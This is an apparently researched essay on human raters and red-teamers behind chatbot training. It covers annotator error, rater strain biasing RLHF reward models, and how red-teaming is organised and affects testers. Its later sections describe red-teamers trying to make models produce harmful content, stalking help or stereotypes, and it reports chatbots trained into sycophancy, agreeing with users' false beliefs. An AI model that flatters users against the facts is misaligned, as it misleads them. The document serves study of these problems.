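Raters who agree without any pressure may still be wrong. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), a set of 1,000 Arabic posts related to anxiety, two annotators labelled each post and agreed on 511. Two of the researchers then reviewed all the labels against the guidelines and changed 120 of those 511, or 23.5%. Among the 489 disagreements, they sided with one annotator 164 times, with the other 245 times and with neither 80 times. If the annotators had met to settle their disagreements, and the one who had followed the guidelines had always prevailed,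 200 of the 1,000 labels would still have been wrong by the reviewers' standard, made up of the 120 they had agreed on and the 80 that neither got right.

The reviewers' standard is also open to question, because one reviewer proposed each label and the other checked it, which is itself a kind of consensus meeting.

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, found something similar in a task much closer to rating chatbots. They asked medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers to find errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Any two annotators gave the same verdict on a section of an answer about 85% of the time, nearly always because neither found an error. Of the 1,741 sections compared, there were only six in which all the annotators found an error.

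The researchers then sent 834 sections to medical experts and professional fact-checkers, mostly because the annotators had disagreed or GPT-5 had flagged a possible error that the annotators had missed. In 70% of the comparisons between an annotator and a medical expert, the expert found an error and the annotator did not. The researchers chose these sections because they suspected errors, so the annotators' overall miss rate must be far lower. Still, the annotators agreed so often largely because they missed the same errors or because most sections had none, and the agreement figure does not distinguish between them.

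The experts also agreed with each other barely more often than chance would predict. When two of them judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but both said "error" so often that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.05. Their verdicts are better evidence than the first annotators', but some of them may be wrong.

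### Correcting an AI's suggestions

Many annotators now start with a label suggested by a model, which they accept or correct. The suggestion can sway them as a forceful colleague would. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of ambiguous videos, annotators agreed with each other more with AI suggestions (0.67) than without them (0.62), on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical labels. But their match with a consensus of six annotators hardly differed, at 0.64 with suggestions and 0.63 without.

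The consensus included the labels being evaluated and may have been wrong. The extra agreement could be useful, for example if suggestions help people mark the same moment as the start of an event. But agreement is a poor measure of quality, because two people who copy the same mistake will agree perfectly.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on how well people catch such mistakes. The researchers showed 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that supposedly came from an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. They had prepared the figures themselves so that they could plant errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure, and used the first three to test whether early mistakes would make people more careful. They found no such effect,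 and a bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers made no difference either.

Some workers had to type the correct figure to reject a suggestion, while others only had to click. Those who had to type rejected fewer suggestions, missing more errors but also raising fewer false alarms. These two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% with typing and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for the workers' characteristics and speed.

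That balance would be different with a better model. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong, someone who accepted everything would be 95% accurate but would catch none of the errors the client pays her to find. A vendor that wants people to challenge a model should therefore not make disagreeing more work than agreeing. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections.

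The study's results on time seem to conflict. In the raw data, time spent had practically no correlation with accuracy (less than 0.04), but in the regression slower workers were more accurate. Both can be true, because the regression compares people who are alike in other ways, such as age and attitude to AI. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Time per table | Accuracy in group A | Accuracy in group B | Average of everyone at that speed |
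|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 66% | – | 66% |
| 60 seconds | 70% | 62% | 66% |
| 80 seconds | – | 66% | 66% |

Within each group, people who take 20 seconds longer are four points more accurate. But group B is slower and less accurate for some other reason, so the link vanishes when the groups are combined. The regression also used four speed bands, so a few people who left the page open would not distort the result. The published figures do not show which of these differences mattered more.

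Slower workers missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms, perhaps because they had more time to doubt correct figures. The workers chose their own pace, as in other studies that only recorded speed, so neither result shows what extra time would do.

Time could not make up for missing knowledge either. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Just 21% got the right answer on one table where the suggestion was correct but seeing why took specialist knowledge of emissions accounting.

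People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, and attitude predicted performance better than age or sex did. However, fewer than half of the workers answered the questions about attitudes, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. The study also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show whether the suggestions made people more or less accurate.

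### The dispute over discretion

The case for strict rules is that a client needs every annotator to use each label the same way. If half the annotators label cyclists as pedestrians, a self-driving car company cannot use the data. Rules also protect workers from low scores based on definitions they were never given, and participants in the wheelchair experiment found the rules more helpful.

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, argue that this consistency often comes from imposing the client's view. They observed work at annotation firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia for several weeks and interviewed 24 annotators, managers and engineers. They found that clients' interests and priorities shaped the labels, whereas earlier research had mostly blamed biased labels on the annotators' own prejudices. Managers passed the clients' categories down as technical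 facts, although they were choices. The Indian annotator whose superiors called him lazy for questioning the difference between dry grass and gravel had a similar experience.

The researchers deliberately chose two firms with clear hierarchies, where they thought decisions would be easier to trace, and with workers from poor backgrounds, among whom they expected tensions over power to be more visible. Their study shows how clients' views get into labels, but not how often this does harm. A client that pays for labels has to define them somehow, and a choice of category can be arbitrary without being unreasonable. The argument is strongest when a category affects people who had no say in it, or when annotators can see that it doesn't work but have no way to say so. Among other things, the researchers propose that firms document who chose the categories and why, which would at least make the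 choice open to challenge.

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to what happens after raters have answered. They reviewed 346 research papers published between 2020 and 2025 and argue that majority voting silences minorities on subjective questions. Suppose 30% of people find a post threatening, and a vendor asks five randomly chosen raters and keeps the majority verdict. The chance that at least three of the five find it threatening is only 16%, so the final dataset will probably label the post harmless, with no sign that nearly a third of people disagree.

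In one experiment that Munir and colleagues cite, changing who sat on a simulated jury changed 14% of the verdicts on whether comments were toxic. They also argue that workers who fear losing their pay give the answer they think the client wants. If so, a vendor may never see disagreement among raters, even if it saves every rater's label.

Their review sometimes goes too far by treating disagreement as valuable almost by definition. Some raters who disagree with the majority have noticed something it missed, but others have misread the question. If two raters disagree about whether ibuprofen is safe for a kidney patient, it would be a mistake to keep both answers out of respect for diversity.

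*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) offers a way to tell these cases apart. It treats annotation as a measuring instrument, which can be reliable (give the same reading each time) without being valid (measure the right thing), like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high. The paper draws on 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects to identify five sources of bad labels. The examples in the table are invented.

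| Source | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A rater forgets an instruction to penalise made-up references | Feedback or retraining |
| Ambiguity | The guidelines don't rank a rude, correct answer against a polite, vague one | Better instructions |
| Impossibility | The prompt refers to a photograph that the rater can't see | Fixing or removing the item |
| Subjectivity | Raters differ on whether a joke is offensive | Clearer instructions or categories |
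| Identity | A chatbot answers a survey meant to collect human preferences | Different annotators |

Low agreement among annotators does not by itself show why they disagree. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated disagreement as error, rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and refused to pay them. If the instructions were ambiguous, the annotators who replace them will disagree just as much. The unpaid annotators will also have learned that it is safer to guess the majority's answer than to give their own.

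A useful test is to give raters the same item again some weeks later. If two people disagree and each repeats their earlier answer, they probably hold different views or read the instructions differently. If their answers change at random, the disagreement was mostly noise. The test needs no answer key, yet a study that Harvey and colleagues cite found it in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of research on language technology.

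The two 2026 papers differ most on how to remedy subjectivity. The table's remedy is to define the question more tightly, while Munir and colleagues would keep the range of answers. The better choice depends on what the client wants to know. If a company has decided that its chatbot should never joke about religion, it needs a clear rule and raters who follow it. But to find out whether its users would be offended, it needs the raters' own reactions, which a rule would distort. A comparison of two chatbot answers often mixes both kinds of question with plain matters of fact, which is a good reason to ask about them separately and keep each rater's answers.

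Harvey and colleagues also recommend letting annotators mark an item as impossible to judge, which would separate faulty items from unclear instructions. Under GlobalLogic's new guidelines, raters could still use that option when a prompt was missing information, but no longer when they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

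## How shared working conditions become errors in a trained model

Taking the majority answer of several raters works well if they make different mistakes. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the client gains no accuracy by paying for the second and third raters.

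A shared deadline can make raters' errors partly correlated. Suppose that on four out of five items a quick read is enough, and each rater is right 90% of the time. On the fifth, the better-written answer contains an error that takes longer to find than the deadline allows, and each rater is right only 40% of the time. Each rater is still right on 80% of all items, but a majority of three is right on 84.8%, instead of the 89.6% expected if their errors were independent. A majority of five reaches only 85.7%, and with more raters accuracy falls back towards 80%, because the majority of a large group is almost always right on the easy items and almost always wrong on the hard ones.

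Raters can make correlated errors in the same way if their rulebook leaves out a rule or their vendor trains them all on the same wrong example. James warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. James also warns that experts with similar backgrounds may amplify their shared biases.

### Raters under strain

Stress could be another shared cause. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) use a rater's "state" to mean her mood, attention and emotional control while she works. They hypothesise that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. These answers acknowledge the user's feelings in the first sentence, validate them without reservation and put off practical advice.

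The strain could come from earlier work, if a vendor moves people from labelling violent content to comparing chatbot answers. It could also come from the comparisons themselves, when users write about abuse or suicide. There is hardly any evidence on whether strain from either source changes raters' preferences.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the possible effect with a simple model. Let p₀ be the probability that a rater prefers the comforting answer under normal conditions, f the fraction of labels that come from raters under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes that probability. The average preference in the data is then

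(1 − f) · p₀ + f · (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + f · δ

Suppose unstrained raters choose the comforting answer 50% of the time, strained raters choose it 65% of the time, and a fifth of the labels come from strained raters. The labels will then favour the comforting answer 53% of the time on average (0.50 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.53). If the developer buys ten times as many labels under the same conditions, it will measure that 53% more precisely but get no closer to 50%. Bad moods that push some raters one way and some the other would average out, but a shift in one direction does not, even if every rater works alone.

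### Bias and precision

Correlation between raters does not change this three-point bias. It reduces precision, because people who share a vendor, a schedule and a set of guidelines give the developer partly the same information. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

D = 1 + (n − 1) · ρ

n is the number of raters in each cluster, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between clusters. Dividing the number of raters by D gives the number of independent raters who would be equally informative. With clusters of 200 and ρ = 0.1, D is 20.9, so 1,000 raters are as informative as about 48 independent ones. The table assumes one label per rater and a true split close to 50–50.

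| How 1,000 raters are grouped | ρ | Equivalent independent raters | Margin of error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clusters | 0 | 1,000 | ±3 points | 3 points |
| 50 clusters of 20 | 0.1 | 345 | ±5 points | 3 points |
| 5 clusters of 200 | 0.1 | 48 | ±14 points | 3 points |
| 5 clusters of 200 | 0.2 | 25 | ±20 points | 3 points |

Clustering therefore makes the bias harder to detect. Hiring more people at the same five vendors helps little, since with ρ = 0.1 even an unlimited number would give no more precision than 50 independent raters. Spreading the work over more vendors would improve precision, but it would not remove a bias they all share.

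The distinction matters less to a developer that uses only one vendor. If vendors differ at random, one vendor's departure from the average is statistically a lack of precision, but the reward model will still learn it because no other vendors' labels offset it.

Nobody has measured ρ among people who rate chatbots. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose 0.1 and 0.2 as illustrative values and cited health surveys and similar studies in which people in the same group gave noticeably similar answers.

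### From labels to the model's answers

In the reward model, a 53% preference corresponds to a difference in reward of

Δr = ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12

How much this difference changes the chatbot depends on λ, the strength of the RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting point. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability before training) · exp(reward / λ)

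The smaller λ is, the further a slight difference in reward can move the model from where it started. An extra reward of 0.12 for one answer multiplies its odds over another by exp(0.12/λ). The next table shows the effect on two answers that would otherwise be equally likely.

| λ | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the favoured answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
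| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

At λ = 1, the model reproduces the raters' 53–47 split in favour of the comforting answer. At λ = 0.1, it gives that answer about three times out of four.

The probability changes much less when one answer is clearly better. Suppose only 40% of raters normally choose the comforting answer, and strain raises this to 43%. If both answers were equally likely before training, then at λ = 0.1 the model's probability of giving the comforting answer rises from 1.7% to 5.6%. The odds have again more than tripled, but the model still gives the other answer about 94% of the time. Small biases in the labels therefore matter most when raters have no strong preference on the merits.

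These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the effect in a deployed model. The formula assumes perfect training on a fixed reward, but real training stops short of that. A real reward model also has to fit a huge number of comparisons at once, so it may not learn a small shift exactly. Later rounds of training with other raters may weaken or reverse the effect.

### What is known about the later steps

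For working conditions to change a model in this way, they must shift the labels, the reward model must learn the shift, and training must pass it on to the chatbot. Evidence on the second and third steps comes from biases that have no proven connection with working conditions.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train several reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to differ mainly in one feature and compared the reward models' choices with the majority verdict of three people. For jargon and for vagueness, the models' choices differed from the majority verdict more than half the time.

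Some of that gap could come from differences between the people who labelled the training data and the people in the test. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models with extra examples in which the jargon-filled answer lost, disagreement over jargon fell by 17 percentage points. Changing the labelled examples therefore changes what a reward model favours, although this does not prove that the original 54.4% caused the problem.

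The best evidence on how reward shapes a model's behaviour concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

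They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the winner agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the rest. This test only selects among answers, but it applies the same kind of pressure as training. According to their theory, though, training has very little to amplify if a model almost never endorses a particular falsehood to begin with.

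Answer length is a similar case. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the labels. Correcting such a bias afterwards can make reward models worse. In another study the paper cites, two methods of reducing the influence of length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where length mattered.

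Deadlines could plausibly add to these biases. A rater who has no time to check an answer still sees that it is long, neatly formatted and full of technical terms. Deadlines are a more convincing example of the model than emotional strain, because it is fairly clear which way they would push the labels. Strain might make one rater grateful for a comforting answer and another impatient with it, so the effects would partly cancel.

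No experiment described so far has tested whether rushed raters favour long or technical answers more than unhurried raters do. Similarly, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people prefer texts containing the words that chatbots overuse, but its results don't show whether this is because of who the raters are or because of the rating task.

### Whether raters drift together

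If conditions gradually change raters' judgement, their labels should drift over a session or a project. Recent studies have found drift, but mostly in individuals. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) reanalysed the work of 2,571 crowdworkers who had each labelled 200 small photographs. Only 18 lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first half and the second. Nine of the 18 passed the attention checks, including one whose accuracy briefly dropped to about 15%. Other workers remained accurate on the same pictures. With about 51 labels per picture, a majority vote would easily correct a few individual lapses.

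Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, which comes closer to showing a shared decline. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of the healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If the time of day caused this, a second opinion from a colleague on the same schedule would be a poor safeguard. But the study is only a rough guide to how raters compare chatbot answers.

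Annotators can also agree less over time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row. Later batches coincided with tests and the end of the semester, which may have led the students to spread the work over more days.

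Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend short, shared periods for labelling each batch. This would probably raise agreement but might not improve accuracy, because people working at the same time in the same circumstances may make the same mistakes. The study had no independent answer key to check accuracy against. Longer gaps were also more common late in the project, so their effect is hard to separate from that of waning engagement.

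An annotator's judgments can shift from one day to the next while staying steady within each day. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, one of two annotators marked 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, and the items came in random order. A vendor that checked only for changes within a session would have missed the increase.

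Some differences that look like drift may be stable differences between people. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of chatbot answers about mental health, one of three experts gave 92% of the answers a 2 for how well they maintained boundaries. Another expert spread their scores between 3 and 5. If a vendor replaced one of these experts with the other halfway through a project, the average score would change even if neither was tired or upset.

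Comparing vendors would be a more direct test of shared conditions, but public datasets often do not record which rater gave which label. The nearest substitute is comparing types of rater. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. On the 2,885 items where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two pairs picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

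The 9.2% figure could arise even if experts and crowdworkers wanted the same things. Suppose that on every item 80% of all people, expert or not, would choose the same one of two answers. Two randomly chosen pairs that each agreed internally would then choose opposite answers 11% of the time. Comparing two pairs of crowdworkers would show how much of the 9.2% is due to chance.

The six chatbots in the dataset ranked in the same order whichever group of raters Jha used, although their win rates moved by up to 2.8 points. Jha calculates that shifts of this size would reorder at least one pair in a ranking of ten models 86% of the time. A developer choosing between two nearly equal versions of a chatbot could therefore get a different result from a different group of raters.

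### Rival explanations and tests

An unusually comforting chatbot is not evidence of strained raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give other possible explanations: the company may have wanted a warm chatbot, features such as voice may make it seem more emotional, or users may read feelings into it. The developer's standing instructions to the model and any later training also affect its tone.

They make five predictions that could help to separate these explanations:

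- Raters' preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing content.
- The comforting style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on factual questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on prompts about trauma.
- Affected models offer more validation for each suggestion of practical help.
- On borderline prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models give support more often than a standard refusal.

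Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires vendors' private records. The second is a weak test because it assumes that a company aiming for warmth would get it equally on every subject. A sensible designer would want a chatbot to be warmer to someone whose mother has died than to someone asking for a train time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that patterns in a model's answers cannot establish the cause.

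Their proposed audit would put 200 prompts to each model, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collect at least five answers to every prompt. Software would measure features such as how early the first validating sentence appears. They plan to test whether these measurements work in a pilot on three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons used to train Tulu, so changes between the versions would be weak evidence of how tired or distressed people affect a model.

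A developer with access to its vendors' records could test the hypothesis much more directly by checking whether the same rater's choices change as she sees more distressing prompts, after allowing for changes in topic, model version and guidelines. If they stay the same, the hypothesis loses much of its support. Checking the reward model against a reserved set of labels, as developers usually do, would not reveal the problem if those labels came from the same raters under the same conditions.

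Deadlines would be easier to study, since a trial would not have to upset anyone. A developer could randomly give some raters 15 minutes and others 30 for the same comparisons, train one reward model on each set of labels, and check which model gives higher scores to answers with known errors. This would test the first two steps together, and training a chatbot on each reward model would test the third.

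Using AI models as judges removes human fatigue but not shared error. If one model grades every answer, its systematic mistakes affect all the labels, and asking it again will not correct them. The judges may also have learned their preferences from human raters. Jha tested three, and all agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This may be because developers had trained the judges on crowdworkers' labels, but Jha had no record of the training data and could not check.

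## How red-teaming is organised and what that does to its findings

Several raters can check one another because they all judge the same two answers, but red-teamers mostly cannot, since each decides what to ask the model. If 99 people find nothing wrong and one gets the model to help a stalker, the fault is real, but a majority vote would discard it.

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) break the job into three steps. The red-teamer takes on the persona of an adversary such as a harasser or a terrorist, invents a plan that person might try, and judges how harmful the model's output is. She may first have to study how such people think and talk. She may also play a harmless user, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who asks for diet advice.

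The failures she is looking for are usually rare, which makes an unsuccessful search hard to interpret. If a model fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs on average once in 1,000 attempts, testers have a 63% chance of seeing it in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. A developer whose testers find nothing in 3,000 attempts can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but only for the kinds of request the testers tried.

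For unusual requests, the number of different people on a team matters more than the number of attempts, because extra attempts do not help if nobody thinks of the request. Suppose one person in 100 would think of trying a certain kind of request. A team of ten has a 10% chance of including such a person, a team of 50 has a 39% chance, and a team of 300 has a 95% chance.

### Who does the testing

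The table shows how each arrangement usually works, though practice varies between companies. Most of the table is based on the essay by Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research. The row on prizes is based on bug bounties, the rewards software companies give outsiders for reporting flaws.

| Arrangement | Pay | Access and time | Secrecy | Who picks the targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
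| In-house team | Salary | Sometimes the model's inner workings; often only shortly before release | Confidentiality agreement | Mostly managers |
| Contracted experts | A fee, or free use of the model, prestige and job prospects | An unreleased model, for one project | Usually a confidentiality agreement | The developer assigns an area |
| Crowdworkers | Per task or per hour | A chat window, for short tasks | The developer decides what to publish | Depends on the instructions |
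| Public event | Usually none | Models that companies agree to provide, for a few days at most | Less secret, but companies control what happens to the findings | Organisers and participants |
| Prize competition | Only for accepted findings | Usually a public version, until a deadline | Often no publication before a fix | The rules define what counts |

Employees are well placed to find flaws that take technical knowledge to spot, but that knowledge can also narrow their search. A researcher quoted in *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) says that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for bugs along the same lines and become less creative. Employees may also overlook harms outside their own experience. Gillespie and colleagues recall that social media companies often underestimated the harm to women and minorities when they initially relied on their own engineers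 to judge harmful posts.

Outside experts can fill some of these gaps. Medical professionals who joined tests of healthcare AI found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked, according to *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026). But experts tend to find problems related to their own fields. OpenAI asked more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and most had a background in cybersecurity or preventing the abuse of online services.

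Experts are also a poor substitute for users. A developer of a therapy chatbot told Ren and colleagues that psychologists had helped guide its training. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but users found them confusing or annoying when a chatbot asked the questions.

Public events bring in far more people. At the 2023 DEF CON, a large hacking conference, over 2,000 volunteers, including novices and children, tried to make leading language models produce harmful content. A random sample of 2,000 people would have an 86% chance of including someone with an idea that occurs to only one person in 1,000. But volunteers have little time to follow up a promising lead, and the companies don't have to act on what the volunteers find.

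Prizes reward persistence, but they are a risky way to earn a living. If a competition pays $5,000 for a qualifying failure and a skilled tester needs 200 hours on average to find one, she averages $25 an hour. But if her chance of success is the same every hour, she has an 82% chance of earning nothing in her first 40 hours. Prizes therefore suit people with another income. They also encourage contestants to look for whatever failures the rules reward. If the prize is for getting past a safety filter, nobody earns anything by reporting that the model gives slightly worse advice to old people. If only the first person to report a fault gets paid, contestants have a reason to hide their leads from one another, and several may waste time on the same one.

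### Anthropic's crowd in 2022

The most detailed public account of crowd red-teaming, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), is now more than four years old. It describes how 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models between November 2021 and June 2022. Workers were instructed to make the AI "behave badly" on topics of their choice. At each turn they saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. These choices also served as preference labels, and Anthropic used some of them to train a reward model that favoured harmless answers.

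Mechanical Turk supplied 307 of the workers, who earned between $7.50 and $9.50 per set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, earning at least $15, California's minimum wage at the time. The other 17 came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and earned $20 an hour. Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on the workers, or about $1.54 per attack.

About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, around 620 each, compared with about 28 each for everyone else. Some workers were much better than others at getting harmful answers. Workers also sometimes submitted the same request repeatedly with a few words changed, which the researchers attribute to the piece rate on Mechanical Turk. These near-copies add little to the range of faults that a developer can find, so the dataset is less varied than its size suggests.

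The crowd missed some faults. Nobody tested whether the models would write harmful code, although their training data included Python programs. Anthropic's staff found a class of successful attacks that did not appear in the crowd's data. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, none gave an age below 25, so the crowd may also have been less likely to think of questions a teenager would ask.

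Other faults were hard for the crowd to judge. Some workers asked the model for bomb-building instructions, and the researchers did not know whether those workers could tell a working design from nonsense, so a confident but useless answer might have counted as a success. The researchers suggested bringing in specialist organisations for such topics.

Even on ordinary topics, people often disagreed about what counted as a success. Three reviewers from a larger group rated each attack in a sample of 1,000 from 0 to 4. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker, corrected for chance, was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. The attackers rated about 35% of their attacks as successes. If that share held in the sample, a value of 0.49 would mean that two people disagreed on nearly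 a quarter of the attacks.

The researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so some disagreement was inevitable. A developer comparing two versions of a model therefore needs the same judges and definition for both. Researchers were still working on the question when *What Counts as Attack Success?* appeared in November 2026.

Anthropic took more care of its crowdworkers than most employers in this field seem to. It warned them about the content, told them to stay within their limits and encouraged breaks. It gave reviewers extra protection because they had to read conversations they had not chosen. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they shared a group chat with the researchers. Anthropic paid them by the hour because professionals had advised it that quotas add to the stress of harmful material, but attackers on Mechanical Turk earned a piece rate.

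The reviewers seemed content. In 49 responses from 15 people, the average rating for feeling "upset" was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, and some called the work fun. But the survey was optional, and anyone who disliked the task could leave. The published ratings do not cover the attackers, although Ganguli and colleagues report that the attackers also enjoyed the work.

### Red-teamers in Chinese organisations

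Red-teamers with regular jobs can have a harder time. For *Organization Matters*, Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it at technology companies, universities and government projects. Fifteen were men, the average age of the group was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience. The researchers recruited them through online platforms and personal referrals, so the interviews show how red-teaming can go wrong but not how often it does.

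A common complaint was that red-teamers came in too late. Eleven people described starting only after developers had built the software, and four described starting just before its release. A serious finding at that stage threatens the launch. On the fifth day of one test, a red-teamer's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. When another team showed that it could reach the controls of a weather-prediction system, a flaw the defenders had no means of fixing, furious managers told the team to stop.

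Such pressure makes a clean report less informative. Suppose half of all models have a serious fault, and a red team that works freely finds and reports it 80% of the time. After a clean report, the chance that the model has the fault is 17%. If pressure reduces the reporting rate to 40%, that chance rises to 38%.

Red-teamers also tended to have little status. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

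Some testers had little freedom to choose their targets. One man tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. At a social media company, four people each monitored a share of a keyword list. This method catches forbidden words but misses harmful answers in ordinary language. It makes more sense if the aim is to satisfy a regulator. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in the industry, since regulators would go after the worst.

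Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support, and colleagues comforted one another or kept quiet. One red-teamer said that staff "have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health".

One of the two women in the study said that men had originally tested her company's systems for AI-generated pornography. Some were uncomfortable and moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they saw as less likely to quit. She said a manager had warned that the work could damage men's health, but apparently nobody was as worried about women's health.

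Ren and colleagues present this as part of a wider pattern, but the evidence for the reassignment is mainly her account of one company. A company could easily check for the problem by comparing the hours its male and female staff spend on such material.

### What the work does to red-teamers

Red-teamers see some of the same material as content moderators and raters, but they also have to prompt the model to produce it. Doing so can lead to moral injury, which is distress at having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's own moral code.

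The evidence is still thin. In the summer of 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (*AURA*, 2024) surveyed 67 and interviewed 22 people who moderate content, label data or test AI, but only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites the study for reports of moral injury, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts, and for the observation that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they felt about themselves. If that holds generally, companies risk losing their best testers first.

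Knowing that the other party is a machine does not seem to remove the stress. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. The participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she was not real. The reaction was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text, as most chatbots do.

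Kim and colleagues measured distress among 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that employers and others often look down on. For 45 minutes, the participants tried to make chatbots produce stereotypes about people like themselves. They rated their distress before and after, and the average rise was about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a normal distribution, about six in seven people would have felt worse afterwards. Participants also came to believe that others saw their group less favourably, though their self-esteem did not clearly change.

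Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, even though screening had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. The study had no control group, so part of the rise could come from 45 minutes of hard and sometimes frustrating work. No participant later reported lasting distress. Most wanted to continue, with 14 saying that 45 minutes was too short, and the researchers report that taking part gave people a sense of agency.

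They were also good at finding the fault, judging 52 of their 82 attempts successful. People who have lived with a stereotype can recognise subtle versions of it. In earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite, members of a targeted group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. The people best able to find a fault may therefore also be the most hurt by it, which is a reason to pay them well and let them stop whenever they like rather than exclude them. Kim and colleagues promised full pay to anyone who stopped early, but the fee was only $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours.

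### Safeguards from other professions

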